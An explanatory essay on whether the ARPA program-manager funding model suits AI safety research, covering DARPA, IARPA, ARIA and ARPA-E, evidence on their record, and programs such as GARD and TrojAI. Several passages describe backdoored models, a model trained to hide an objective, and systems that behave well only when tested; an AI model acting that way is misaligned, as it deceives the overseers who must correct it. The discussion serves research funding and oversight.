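# The ARPA program-manager model as a way to fund AI safety research

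## What an ARPA agency is and how its programs work

An ARPA agency is a government body that funds research by temporarily hiring experts as program managers and giving each a budget, a deadline and wide discretion to pursue one technical goal. Universities, companies and laboratories do the research under contract, and a program is the set of contracts that serve the goal. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the United States founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA, adding a D for Defense. DARPA has funded work on AI safety, as have two agencies that follow its example: the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves American intelligence agencies, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

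### DARPA's origins and reputation

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. By DARPA's own account (2016), the launch suggested that the United States was falling behind in military technology, and President Eisenhower responded by creating the agency, then called ARPA, early the next year. It began with three presidential priorities: space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. Its best-known results since then are stealth aircraft and Arpanet, the network that grew into the internet.

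Explanations of that record usually start with how briefly people stay. Managers and office directors generally serve four or five years, and their identity badges show the expiry date. The argument is that people who cannot build a career at the agency have little reason to avoid risks, and that newcomers feel no loyalty to a predecessor's projects. DARPA accepts the resulting loss of institutional memory, on the grounds that a veteran who remembers a failure may block an idea that has since become practical. Its example is stealth aircraft, which became practical only after new radar-absorbent materials and computer-assisted flight controls arrived in the 1970s.

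The organisation is also flat. Windham (2019), in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, counts two levels of approval between a manager and a new program, the office director and the agency director, each with a deputy. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it has no buildings or permanent research staff to keep occupied when a subject is no longer promising. Windham credits this and the short programs with making it easy for the agency to move on from computer networking and later take up biology. Having no laboratories also keeps the agency cheap to run. Grayson (2020), in *DARPA's Innovation Model*, a talk he gave as head of one of its technical offices, put overhead at about 5% of the budget.

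DARPA also tolerates failure. In 2010 and 2011 it flew an experimental glider designed to travel at twenty times the speed of sound. Both flights ended after about nine minutes, and the first had been planned to last thirty. DARPA still named the glider's manager its Program Manager of the Year for 2011. It is less tolerant when more money is at stake. One deputy office director said that "if you're spending $80 million, you'd like it to work," but considered a $10 million gamble more acceptable.

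Most of this testimony comes from DARPA's own staff or from scholars who know the agency well, and it concerns a single organisation. Short tenures and a flat structure are easy to copy, but DARPA also has advantages that are harder to reproduce. Windham attributes its political survival to its defence role, its past successes and the fact that it does not threaten other research agencies' budgets. It also has the armed forces close at hand as a customer.

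### The life of a program

A DARPA program starts only if a program manager wants to run it, even when office directors favour the topic. IARPA has likewise said that it will not start a program without both a powerful idea and an exceptional person to manage it. The manager visits laboratories, holds workshops and sends out requests for information. Researchers answer these requests fairly freely because DARPA promises to keep the replies private. The agency can also fund a seedling, a preliminary project meant, according to DARPA, to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

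The idea then has to survive the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions that George Heilmeier, ARPA's director in the mid-1970s, wrote for anyone proposing a program. In paraphrase:

- What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
- Who would care if it succeeded, and what would change?
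- What could go wrong, and what is there to gain?
- What will it cost?
- Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Managers spend months refining their answers. They argue their case first within their own technical office and then before an agency-wide council, where they have to persuade people who are not experts in the field. The director and deputy director make the final decision themselves because DARPA wanted to avoid the compromises that committee votes tend to produce.

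After a program is approved, the agency publishes a solicitation that sets out the goals and invites proposals. DARPA and IARPA often issue it as a broad agency announcement. The goals can be very concrete. In 2016 DARPA asked for a spaceplane booster able to carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days, and left the method to the bidders. A looser kind of solicitation covers a whole office instead of one program. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) appeared in June 2026 and stays open for a year. It requires teams to submit an abstract first, and only those invited may send a full proposal. Reviewers look first at scientific and technical merit, then at relevance to DARPA's mission, then at the plan for producing resilient software, and last at whether the costs are realistic. The agencies call the teams that do a program's research "performers"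 (ARIA calls them Creators). They may work under an ordinary contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction", a flexible agreement free of most federal procurement rules.

Government experts review the proposals with outside advice, and the agency sometimes overrules them. DARPA likes to tell of an engineer who promised armour that would make vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs. The experts thought a doubling was probably the limit and recommended rejection. DARPA funded the work anyway and reports a tenfold improvement. (Cases in which the experts turned out to be right make less good stories, and the agency does not tell any.)

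A program commonly has several performers, and Windham gives two possible reasons. The manager may want to try rival approaches to the same problem to see which works, or the goal may require several complementary parts. In the second case, the solicitation usually divides the work into technical areas (TA1, TA2 and so on), and each team bids for one or more.

The work is funded in phases, and after each one the manager may continue, change or end a team's contract. Managers set milestones in advance to inform that choice, although Windham notes that DARPA's directors have differed over how firmly to hold people to them. Some have declined to judge projects by the original targets, which can prove unrealistic, while others have required formal approval for any change. An agency can also stop a whole program early. DARPA's ALASA program aimed to launch small satellites cheaply from a conventional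 aircraft, using a new propellant. DARPA ended development of the launch vehicle at the end of 2015, after tests showed that the propellant was dangerously volatile and while commercial companies were bringing down the cost of reaching orbit.

ARPA agencies differ in how they evaluate their programs. DARPA has no separate evaluation office, and its managers and their superiors judge progress continually. IARPA relies more on a test and evaluation team, which is independent of the performers and measures their results. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, when Jason Matheny directed IARPA in the 2010s, about a quarter of a program's budget went to testing, or around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program.

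The last step is transition, the handover of results to an organisation that will use and maintain them. One DARPA manager estimated that it can take five or ten years, which is longer than most managers stay. A military service may adopt the technology and pay for its further development, or a company may turn it into a product. Often neither happens, because turning a working prototype into something people can rely on takes much more time and money. If the results are promising, the agency may start a follow-on program. Otherwise, it spends the money elsewhere. DARPA's *Our Research* says in a notice to visitors to its archive that the people who ran a finished program may no longer be available to answer questions about it.

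### The contrast with a conventional grant

At the US National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health, the applicant normally chooses the research question. A biologist, for example, proposes a project she wants to do. Peer reviewers from her field rate it against competing proposals, partly on the strength of her earlier work, and the agency funds those rated near the top. After that, she largely decides the direction of the research.

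In an ARPA program, the manager sets the goal and applicants compete over how to reach it. Matheny, then IARPA's director, told reporters in March 2018 that the agency runs tournaments in which several teams pursue the same technical targets, according to Defense Daily. IARPA was looking for at least a tenfold improvement on the state of the art. After the award, the manager compares the teams, gets them to share what they have learned, and moves money away from work that isn't making progress.

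Both arrangements can go wrong. A panel that ranks proposals by consensus may reject an unusual one that a single reviewer strongly favors. An ARPA agency will fund the unusual idea, but it can then spend tens of millions of dollars on one manager's judgment, and a mistaken manager can have half a dozen good teams working on the wrong problem. The approval council, the milestones and the end date limit the damage but don't prevent it. The two systems also overlap somewhat, since DARPA consults expert reviewers and gives grants to universities.

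### Three agencies compared

DARPA is by far the largest of the three agencies whose budgets are at least partly public. In 2020, Grayson reported that it had a budget of about $3.5 billion and about 100 managers, or roughly $35 million a year for each. Its fiscal 2026 budget is nearly a quarter higher, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

IARPA's *History* dates the agency to 2007, though an older version of its website gives 2006. Its founders wanted it to do for the intelligence agencies what DARPA did for the military. It has since launched about 90 programs. The government keeps its budget secret, but Matheny said in 2018 that most of its research was unclassified, because secrecy limits who can take part. IARPA's managers therefore look for harmless stand-ins for sensitive problems. In one example Matheny gave, they ask for software that finds break dancing in videos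 when they really want to spot terrorist activity.

ARIA is the youngest agency and has no built-in customer, whereas DARPA's managers can take a prototype to the Air Force. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* describes its purpose as breakthroughs "that benefit everyone", and warns that many of the people it funds will miss their targets. The British science ministry, DSIT, set aside £184 million for ARIA in 2025/26. ARIA's managers are called Programme Directors, and ARIA (2025) announced a second cohort of eight. ARIA (2025) also lists forthcoming funding calls with their budgets, including a £50 million programme for 10 to 15 projects.

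| | DARPA | IARPA | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 1958 | 2007 | Act of Parliament 2022; formally established January 2023 |
| Annual budget | $4.322 billion (fiscal 2026) | Secret | £184 million (2025/26 allocation) |
| Number of managers | About 100 (2020) | More than 100 in total since founding | Eight in the second cohort (2025) |
| Length of service | Typically about four years | Three to five years | Fixed term of a few years |
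| Intended user of results | US armed services, sometimes by way of companies | US intelligence agencies | Society at large; no single customer |
| Degree of secrecy | Mixed: some research open, some classified | Secret budget, mostly unclassified research (2018) | Largely open |

Both American agencies have been changing. *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office* (Tucker and Madhani, 2025) reported in August 2025 that IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, would also cut its budget by more than $700 million a year. IARPA survived and now sits within that office's unit for economic security and emerging technology, and it has had a new director since December 2025. In April 2026 it released five AI-focused programs under a framework meant to speed up delivery (IARPA, 2026), and in July it opened an online marketplace where intelligence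 agencies can browse existing products (IARPA, 2026). In its recruitment notice, IARPA still offers managers terms of three to five years and asks candidates to pitch a program by answering Heilmeier's questions. But its emphasis has moved towards getting finished technology into use quickly, so the IARPA of the 2010s is probably the better guide to the model.

DARPA has shifted in a similar direction, though less far. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) reports that the agency is adding faster deployment of AI and robotics to its long-term research. In May 2026, DARPA renamed one of the two offices, the Information Innovation Office (I2O), whose work includes AI. It is now the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name revived from the 1960s. Older documents about DARPA's AI programs may therefore refer to the office as the Information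 Innovation Office or I2O.

### What "AI safety research" covers

The term "AI safety" covers problems that have little in common technically. One of the more modest is the reliability of classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Researchers want a classifier to have adversarial robustness, which means it keeps working correctly when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. They also want to find Trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model and that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Other work tries to explain to users why a model gave the answer it did. Formal verification is more demanding. It means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification. The most ambitious problem is controlling systems more capable than people, which means getting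 them to pursue what their developers intend and keeping the power to correct or stop them if they do not. Much of the current concern about control involves frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

The ARPA agencies have spread their programs unevenly over this range. DARPA's GARD and Explainable AI belong near the modest end, as does IARPA's TrojAI. DARPA's AI Forge concerns frontier models, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI was aimed at the far end. Even a single document can mix problems from different parts of the range. In its June 2026 announcement, the Information Processing Techniques Office asks for energy-efficient, trustworthy AI for soldiers, and in the next sentence for ways to reduce "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". A manager can count a classifier's mistakes on a set of test images, but no comparably simple count shows whether people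 could keep control of a system that outthinks them. A program's success on the first problem is therefore only weak evidence about the second.

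## Deciding whether an AI safety problem suits an ARPA program

Scholars who study the ARPA model tend to recommend it for a narrow class of problems. *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2019), recommends it only for mission-driven work on immature technology in fields that markets and ordinary grants serve badly. In a 2020 University of Cambridge announcement, Goldstein said that ARPA "is not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that no evidence suggested it would work well as a general fund for science.

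### The conditions for a good fit

A mission is a practical purpose against which a manager can judge results. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, exists partly to cut emissions and energy imports, so its managers can prefer a cheaper battery to a more elegant one. Cook-Deegan (1997), in *Does NIH Need a DARPA?*, lists a clear mission and expert staff among the things DARPA's effectiveness depends on. "Making AI safe" is too broad for a manager to judge results against, but "finding hidden triggers in models that the government did not train" is narrow enough.

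The condition about immaturity is based on the S-curve, a common model of how technologies develop. Performance improves slowly while researchers work out the basics, then quickly, then hardly at all as the approach nears its limits. Azoulay and his co-authors place ARPA programs near the bottom of the curve. At that stage, a new approach often performs worse than the one it might replace, so companies have little reason to fund it.

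ARPA-E's managers deliberately look for neglected areas, which they call "white space". Energy storage firms made up only 6% of American clean-technology start-ups in 2010, but more than a third of the start-ups ARPA-E funded that year. Solar firms made up a fifth of American clean-technology start-ups and received one award. One public company told government auditors that ARPA-E's projects would not qualify for the company's own funding, because its management wanted a return of at least 20% a year.

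Because program managers serve short terms, progress on the problem has to be measurable within a few years. Heilmeier's question about tests is a check on this. ARPA-E's program on electric-car batteries gives an example of a good measure. It called for batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. Anyone with a battery and the right equipment could check the storage figure.

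Someone also has to use the result. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E has no built-in customer, and the studies of its start-ups suggest that this matters a lot.

### What studies of ARPA agencies have found

ARPA-E is easier to study than DARPA because it collects outside reviews of every proposal but lets its managers ignore them. It is also small, with an annual budget that has ranged from around $200 million to $450 million, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*.

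*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,287 young American firms, 25 of which had won ARPA-E money in 2010. The others included firms that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged, and firms funded by an older Energy Department office. After adjustment for each firm's age, sector, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, ARPA-E's firms filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies over the next four years (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2 times). Neither the rejected applicants nor the firms funded by the older office patented more than average, so public money alone doesn't explain the difference.

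The business results were less impressive. ARPA-E's firms were no more likely than similar companies to survive until 2019, be acquired or go public. The study also detected no advantage in raising venture capital, but with so few firms it could easily have missed one. Its interval estimate ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times the rate of comparable companies.

Goldstein and her co-authors also couldn't tell whether ARPA-E had made its firms more inventive or had chosen inventive ones. More than half the winners had a patent application and venture capital before the award. They adjusted for both, but they couldn't adjust for whatever else a manager noticed in a proposal.

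The choice of comparison group also affects how successful ARPA-E appears. Rejected applicants raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of ordinary clean-technology firms, so ARPA-E's winners look excellent beside them but average among clean-technology firms generally. According to the summary in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the National Academies' August 2026 evaluation found that companies that won awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants, which is the more flattering comparison.

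*ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (Physics Today, 2020) collected other complaints about the 2020 study from ARPA-E's defenders. An agency spokesperson objected that the study left out companies that grew from university projects, such as the battery firm QuantumScape. Goldstein replied that only firms already incorporated at the time of the award allowed a fair comparison. Arunava Majumdar, the agency's first director, said its job was research, not creating businesses. Norm Augustine, who had chaired the report that led to ARPA-E's creation, distrusted patents as a measure because some organisations file four or five where one would do. His point weakens the study's main positive result, since ARPA-E celebrates patents and a manager who can end a contract is well placed to encourage them.

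In *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti examined nearly 4,000 Energy Department awards from 2010 to 2015. ARPA-E's awards had at least five times the odds of producing both a publication and a patent, compared with similar awards from the rest of the department. The agency's practical aims apparently did not reduce the new knowledge its awards produced.

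These studies compare whole agencies. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied one feature, the manager's freedom to overrule reviewers. Using review scores for 1,216 proposals, they worked out which ones each program would have funded if it had chosen the same number strictly by average score. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded. Random selection would have raised that figure to about 69%, so managers were taking some account of the reviews. Among proposals with the same average score, managers tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed and those that a reviewer had called "creative". A proposal with one enthusiastic supporter had a good chance even if another reviewer disliked it.

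The low-scoring projects then did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and commercial interest. There was one notable exception. Projects that would have lost on their harshest review were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney had no way to observe the high-scoring proposals that managers passed over, because nobody funded them. Their results therefore show that overruling reviewers did little visible harm in the short run, which is a weaker claim than that managers choose better than panels do. (Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

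Managers can also correct their choices later. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) reported that projects whose time or budget ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs. This is consistent with managers cutting the weakest projects, although losing money would also make a project less productive.

The figures for DARPA itself are more recent and less settled. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025), a preliminary draft, examines awards from 2012 to 2019. Organisations where the program manager had once worked or studied received, on average, several times as much money as other recipients. They also produced more patents, and those patents were cited more often, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation. The draft attributes the pattern to managers knowing things about their former colleagues' abilities that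 do not appear in a proposal.

Yerger (2024), in *A Case Study on DARPA*, is more sceptical and doubts that the model has lasted even at DARPA, which invented it. In 1972, Congress limited the agency to research with direct military uses. An annual budget and a description of work for each program replaced lump-sum funding, and directors' appointments now follow changes of presidential administration. From 2001, DARPA gave its main contracts almost exclusively to established companies, with start-ups and universities joining as junior partners. Yerger cites Benjamin Reinhardt, who sorted the achievements on DARPA's own timeline and found that over 70% of the exceptional ones dated from the agency's first fourteen years, before 1972.

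Yerger concedes that the Cold War may explain this just as well as independence does. The count also favors older inventions, since one from 1969 has had decades longer to become famous than one from 2015. His account of ARPA-E is more worrying for anyone planning a new agency. Support staff there outnumber program managers, and the agency depends on the Energy Department for its money, which threatens its freedom to choose programs. A funder who creates program-manager jobs without that independence may end up with an ordinary grant office.

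### The selection problem

Much of the enthusiasm for the ARPA model comes from a few successes, such as the internet and stealth aircraft. People seldom mention Project AGILE, which ARPA ran for over a decade during the Vietnam War. Its weapons work included chemical agents, its manager was convicted of embezzlement, and secrecy protected it from scrutiny. Failed imitations of ARPA are even easier to overlook. Few people who propose a new ARPA mention the Energy Department's small division for novel, high-risk research, which ran from 1977 to 2000, long before ARPA-E. The National Academies note that the division remained firmly embedded in the department's structure.

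Successful ARPA programs had strong managers and short deadlines, but we can't tell whether those features helped without knowing how many failed programs had them too. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that empowered program directors and active management could help create the conditions for success, but that "their presence does not ensure success" and their absence would not guarantee failure. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (2019), Cheney and Van Atta point out that many studies of DARPA drew their conclusions from one part of the agency or one moment in its history.

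Calculations of the return on public money can make the same mistake. David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first program directors, added up the value of three companies that had grown from its projects and got $8.5 billion, about two and a half times everything the agency had spent. He likened this to an annual return of 19%. But the sum credits ARPA-E with the full value of companies that private investors also paid for, and it uses 2020 valuations. A funder needs to know the program's additionality, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, and adding up the value of successful companies does not measure this.

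Defenders of the model reasonably answer that an agency can be a great success even though its typical project is nothing special, if one Arpanet makes up for hundreds of failures. Small studies can't confirm this either. If one project in 200 changed the world, a sample of 165 projects, the number Goldstein and Kearney had, would contain no such project about 44% of the time. The evidence does suggest that ARPA managers find or produce inventive teams, but it doesn't show that the model would beat other ways of spending the same money. A funder interested in AI safety therefore has to look at the particular problem.

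### Four AI safety problems

The table applies the conditions to four problems, and its entries are judgments. It has no mission column because all four problems can be tied to a practical purpose.

| Problem | Room to improve | Neglect by markets and grants | Measurable within a few years | Likely user | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting trojans | Large | Considerable | Yes, with planted trojans | Agencies and firms that use models trained elsewhere | Good fit |
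| Explaining what a model computes | Large | Partial, since AI companies also fund it | Only for a specific use | Developers and auditors | Fits if the manager fixes the use first |
| Verifying software | Mostly in cost and scale | Shrinking | Yes | Makers of critical software | Good fit where someone can write the specification |
| Aligning systems more capable than their overseers | Very large | Partial | No agreed measure | A few frontier developers | Poor fit as a single program |

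Trojan detection is the easiest case because the evaluators can know which models contain trojans. They train models, plant trojans in some of them, and count how often each funded team's detector picks the right ones. A model's buyer has an interest in the result but usually can't inspect how the seller trained it, so public money has a role. The main danger is that teams learn to find the evaluators' trojans but not an enemy's. A program manager can reduce that danger by changing how the evaluators build the models between rounds.

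Explaining what a model computes is harder to score. There is no list of a real model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so an explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong. Asking users whether they like it doesn't test whether it is correct. A program manager can instead choose a use for the explanations and test how well they serve it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. An ARPA program could repeat this exercise with harder cases, but it might then neglect explanations that are useful for purposes other than finding hidden objectives.

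Software verification has an unusually clear test of success, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Proofs long took too much work to write for most software, which made verification a natural subject for an agency willing to pay for better tools. The case for funding those tools is getting weaker as language models become good at writing proofs and companies see a use for them. A new program would do more good by working on how to write specifications that capture what people want, which remains difficult. Engineers can often write one for a file system or an aircraft controller, but nobody knows how to write one for "does not manipulate its users". If the specification describes the wrong property, even a perfect proof would not reduce the danger.

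Aligning systems more capable than their overseers meets the conditions about mission and immaturity better than any of the others, but it fails on measurement. An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right can't score it, and a system that behaves well during a test may share its developers' aims or may just have recognised the test. The failure people fear most might happen only once, after the system has become too powerful to correct.

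In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model to label training examples for a much stronger one, as a stand-in for a human supervising a superhuman system. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels the strong model recovers when it trains on the weak model's labels instead. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% with correct labels and 75% with weak ones, it has recovered half the gap. A program manager could set a target for this share. But researchers can only calculate it for questions whose answers they already know, and a high score would not show that a system was honest about questions that no person could check.

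One reply is that finding the measure can itself be the goal of a program. The work of J. C. R. Licklider, the ARPA manager whose funding led towards the internet and personal computing, gives this some support. By Yerger's account, he had an ambitious vision but no specific set of goals and no roadmap, so a strict rule requiring measurable milestones might have ruled out the agency's most famous achievement. Still, Licklider's researchers had a kind of feedback that alignment researchers lack. When a computer network fails to carry messages, its users notice, whereas a failed alignment method could look exactly like one that worked.

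A program to find a measure would therefore need a way to show that a proposed measure doesn't work. One team could build models with known defects, such as a hidden goal or a habit of hiding mistakes, while other teams proposed measures without knowing which models had which defects. An independent evaluator would count the misses and false alarms, then repeat the test on new kinds of defects and on stronger models. If the measures stopped working at each step up in capability, that would be an important finding, and the manager should end the program. If they kept working, a larger program could use them. Even then, someone would have to judge whether they would still work on models that outthink their overseers. It therefore makes sense to fund a small measurement program, but not a large program to "solve alignment" by a fixed date.

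### Other ways to pay for the work

AI safety problems that don't suit an ARPA program still need funding. John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, two former DARPA managers, object to the American fashion for "ARPAs for everything". According to the summary in Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week*, they argue that goal-oriented research cannot solve all the problems with American innovation.

Open grants are better when nobody knows which question to ask. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, which invites researchers from many fields to propose their own work. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and made awards to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most £450,000 each. One manager's mistake can't misdirect all 60. Experience with military research also favours leaving the question open.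 The US Air Force used to tell small companies what technology it wanted, but later let them propose their own ideas. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* describes the reform as compelling evidence that changing how governments buy research can greatly improve the outcome. The drawback of open grants is that nobody is responsible for making the projects fit together.

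**Philanthropic grants** can move faster, fund work across borders and support people or organisations without a detailed plan. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call, and at first asked applicants only for a short expression of interest. A foundation can also fund a subject that a government finds embarrassing. But it has no armed forces waiting to use the results, and in a small field a few grant-makers can influence what gets studied as much as any ARPA manager.

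**Focused research organisations** are non-profit teams formed to build one tool or dataset, typically over about five years and for tens of millions of dollars. They suit work that needs full-time engineers working together, which universities rarely reward and companies can't easily sell. For example, the Lean Focused Research Organization, founded in 2023, develops the proof checker Lean. Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) argues for independent research organisations, saying that privately managed groups are more efficient because the people who design the research control the money. It describes DARPA's empowered managers as an example of the same principle. A focused research organisation takes this principle further by putting the manager and the researchers on one team, but it loses the competition between teams that lets an ARPA manager compare approaches.

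**Prizes** are good for finding solvers whom no funder would have thought to ask, and the sponsor pays mainly for success. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, ended in August 2025 with a $4 million first prize for software that finds and repairs flaws in code. But a prize needs a good measure even more than an ARPA program does, because no manager is there to notice if contestants are scoring well without producing anything useful. Prizes would suit trojan detection or software verification, but would be a poor choice for alignment until someone finds a reliable measure.

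Researchers inside AI companies have the best access to frontier models and to the computing power needed to train and study them, and their results can go straight into a product. But outsiders have little say over whether the research continues. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to align systems much smarter than people, but it dissolved the team responsible in May 2024.

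## Appointing the program manager and setting their authority

ARPA agencies give program managers unusual power. Jinendra Ranka, who managed programs at DARPA from 2008 to 2013, writes in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (2019) that a manager effectively becomes the program's "CEO, COO, CTO, and CFO" once a program is approved. In his comparison, the agency director and the office director are the board of directors, who can demand changes to a program or end it.

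### What the manager can decide alone

A manager proposes the problem, but the agency director has to approve it. DARPA doesn't promise to fund a candidate's idea when it hires them, and Ranka says approval can take from a few weeks to years. Candidates pitch a program at their interview, but in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott estimates that about nine in ten end up running a modified version or something else. Elliott, a physicist who managed DARPA programs from 2017 to 2023, had pitched AI for scientific modelling. He launched a program on AI that could coach small teams of people before his original idea became a full program.

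After approval, the manager writes the solicitation, which takes about a month. Much of the manager's influence comes from this document, because it defines what counts as a solution. DARPA's GARD program, for example, aimed to protect AI models against inputs designed to deceive them. Its solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), told teams not to invent new attacks, so they would test their defences only against already published ones. A manager can also depart from an agency's habits. IARPA usually runs tournaments, but the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) told the winning teams that they were not competing with each other and should share what they learned.

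Accounts differ on how managers choose the teams. Jackel (2019), in *Program Management at DARPA*, describes appointing a handful of government employees to review perhaps a hundred proposals with him. They ranked the proposals, and the director decided how far down the list the money would go. Elliott picked the teams himself and asked his office's leaders to sign off on the choice. At IARPA, managers use their own judgment or a small panel's, as its former director Jason Matheny explained in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. Outside experts don't have the last word in any of these arrangements, which is why a manager can fund a proposal that they dislike. (A manager who appoints the reviewers, as Jackel did, may seldom need to overrule them.)

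The manager also controls the budget, but only a contracting officer can sign or change a government contract. In GARD, that officer had sole discretion over the type of agreement and negotiated its terms. IARPA and the Army issued TrojAI's solicitation together, so it listed an Army contracting officer and an Army program manager beside IARPA's own manager. A funder that copies the program manager's job but keeps a slow contracting office will lose much of the benefit. DARPA recruits experienced contracting staff who have shown they can devise new kinds of agreement, and it tries to avoid redundant procedures.

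Managers can move money between teams more easily if the agreements allow for it from the start. In GARD's solicitation, DARPA reserved the right to fund proposals in increments and to make later phases optional, while TrojAI offered teams one year of work with an option for a second. If a team disappoints, the agency can decline the option. To stop sooner, DARPA cuts the contract back to the work already done plus a final report. Matheny says IARPA's programs usually have a disciplined way of dropping unsuccessful teams every year.

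Program managers work with little supervision. Jackel reported to senior management about once a year on each program and otherwise had nearly full autonomy, and Elliott describes a similar annual review. A program can therefore go in the wrong direction for most of a year before anyone senior to the manager has a scheduled chance to notice. ARIA's arrangements are more visible to outsiders because it publishes a thesis for each programme, explaining the goal and the reasoning behind it, as well as revisions to the thesis.

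### How long managers should serve

Agencies limit a manager's power partly by limiting the manager's term. Ranka's first contract lasted two years, after which DARPA could decline to renew it. He says managers typically serve three to five years, which means DARPA replaces about a fifth of them each year. Defenders of short terms expect managers to take more risks, since in a place that only fires people for mistakes, as one DARPA office director put it, "you do just enough not to mess up." They also expect managers to be more willing to cut inherited work that isn't succeeding.

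Programs last about as long as their managers stay. DARPA planned four years of research for GARD, and Ranka says teams typically start work about six months after approval, although the stages he lists add up to nearly eight months. Even a manager who won approval on their first day would therefore need at least four and a half years to see such a program through, so it is normal for a program to change managers partway through. The new manager probably wanted to do something else, since Ranka says people typically don't come to DARPA to run other people's programs.

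Inheriting a program can still help a new manager. Jackel, who knew machine learning but had no direct experience of robotics, took over two robotics programs that were nearly finished. He spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, then proposed three programs of his own to fix the weaknesses he had seen.

Short service also encourages managers to take on too much. Elliott told Statecraft that managers start thinking about their next program as soon as they sell one, because they have only four to six years. He counted this among his own mistakes. DARPA's managers hold frequent calls with their teams, visit them and bring everyone together every six months, and he overlooked things when he tried to do this for too many programs at once.

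Some knowledge survives because people come back or are promoted. Ranka became a deputy office director at IARPA, ran a company, and returned to DARPA in 2022 as director of its Defense Sciences Office, according to IARPA's *Our People*. By his account, most DARPA office directors have been program managers, so the people who review a program usually know how to run one, though they may not know much about its subject.

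### Four AI programs that changed managers

All four of the AI programs in the table had at least two managers.

| Program | Manager at launch | Later manager | Time of the change | Main source of continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | David Gunning | Matt Turek | 2019 | A successor who already worked at DARPA |
| GARD (DARPA) | Hava Siegelmann | Bruce Draper | After the February 2019 solicitation | A detailed plan and a separate evaluation team |
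| TrojAI (IARPA) | Jeff Alstott | Kristopher Reese | Probably 2022 or later | Independent testers and their collection of models |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | David "davidad" Dalrymple | Nora Ammann | 2026 | A successor who had helped run the programme from the start |

Explainable AI, which funded ways for AI systems to explain their answers to users, had the simplest handover. Turek joined DARPA as a program manager in July 2018, according to DARPA's *Matt Turek*, so he had time to learn about the program before taking it over from Gunning. He stayed at DARPA much longer than managers usually do, becoming deputy director of the Information Innovation Office in 2022 and its acting director in 2025, so the office still had a senior leader who knew the program.

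GARD depended more on its written plan. Siegelmann's solicitation divided four years into three phases and set the measures for each. It also assigned one team, separate from those building defences, to maintain a test system and a library of known attacks. Draper therefore inherited both a plan and a team to check whether the defences worked. The drawback of such a detailed plan is that the new manager also inherits the old one's assumptions.

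TrojAI's May 2019 solicitation named Alstott as the program's manager at IARPA. An archived copy of IARPA's *Our Program Managers* from December 2020 still lists him as running TrojAI and two other programs. He later worked on technology policy at the White House and at RAND, a research organisation (SCAI's *Jeff Alstott*). Reese joined IARPA in May 2022, according to The Org's *Kristopher R*, an unofficial staff profile. If that date is right, Alstott or an interim manager must have run TrojAI until then.

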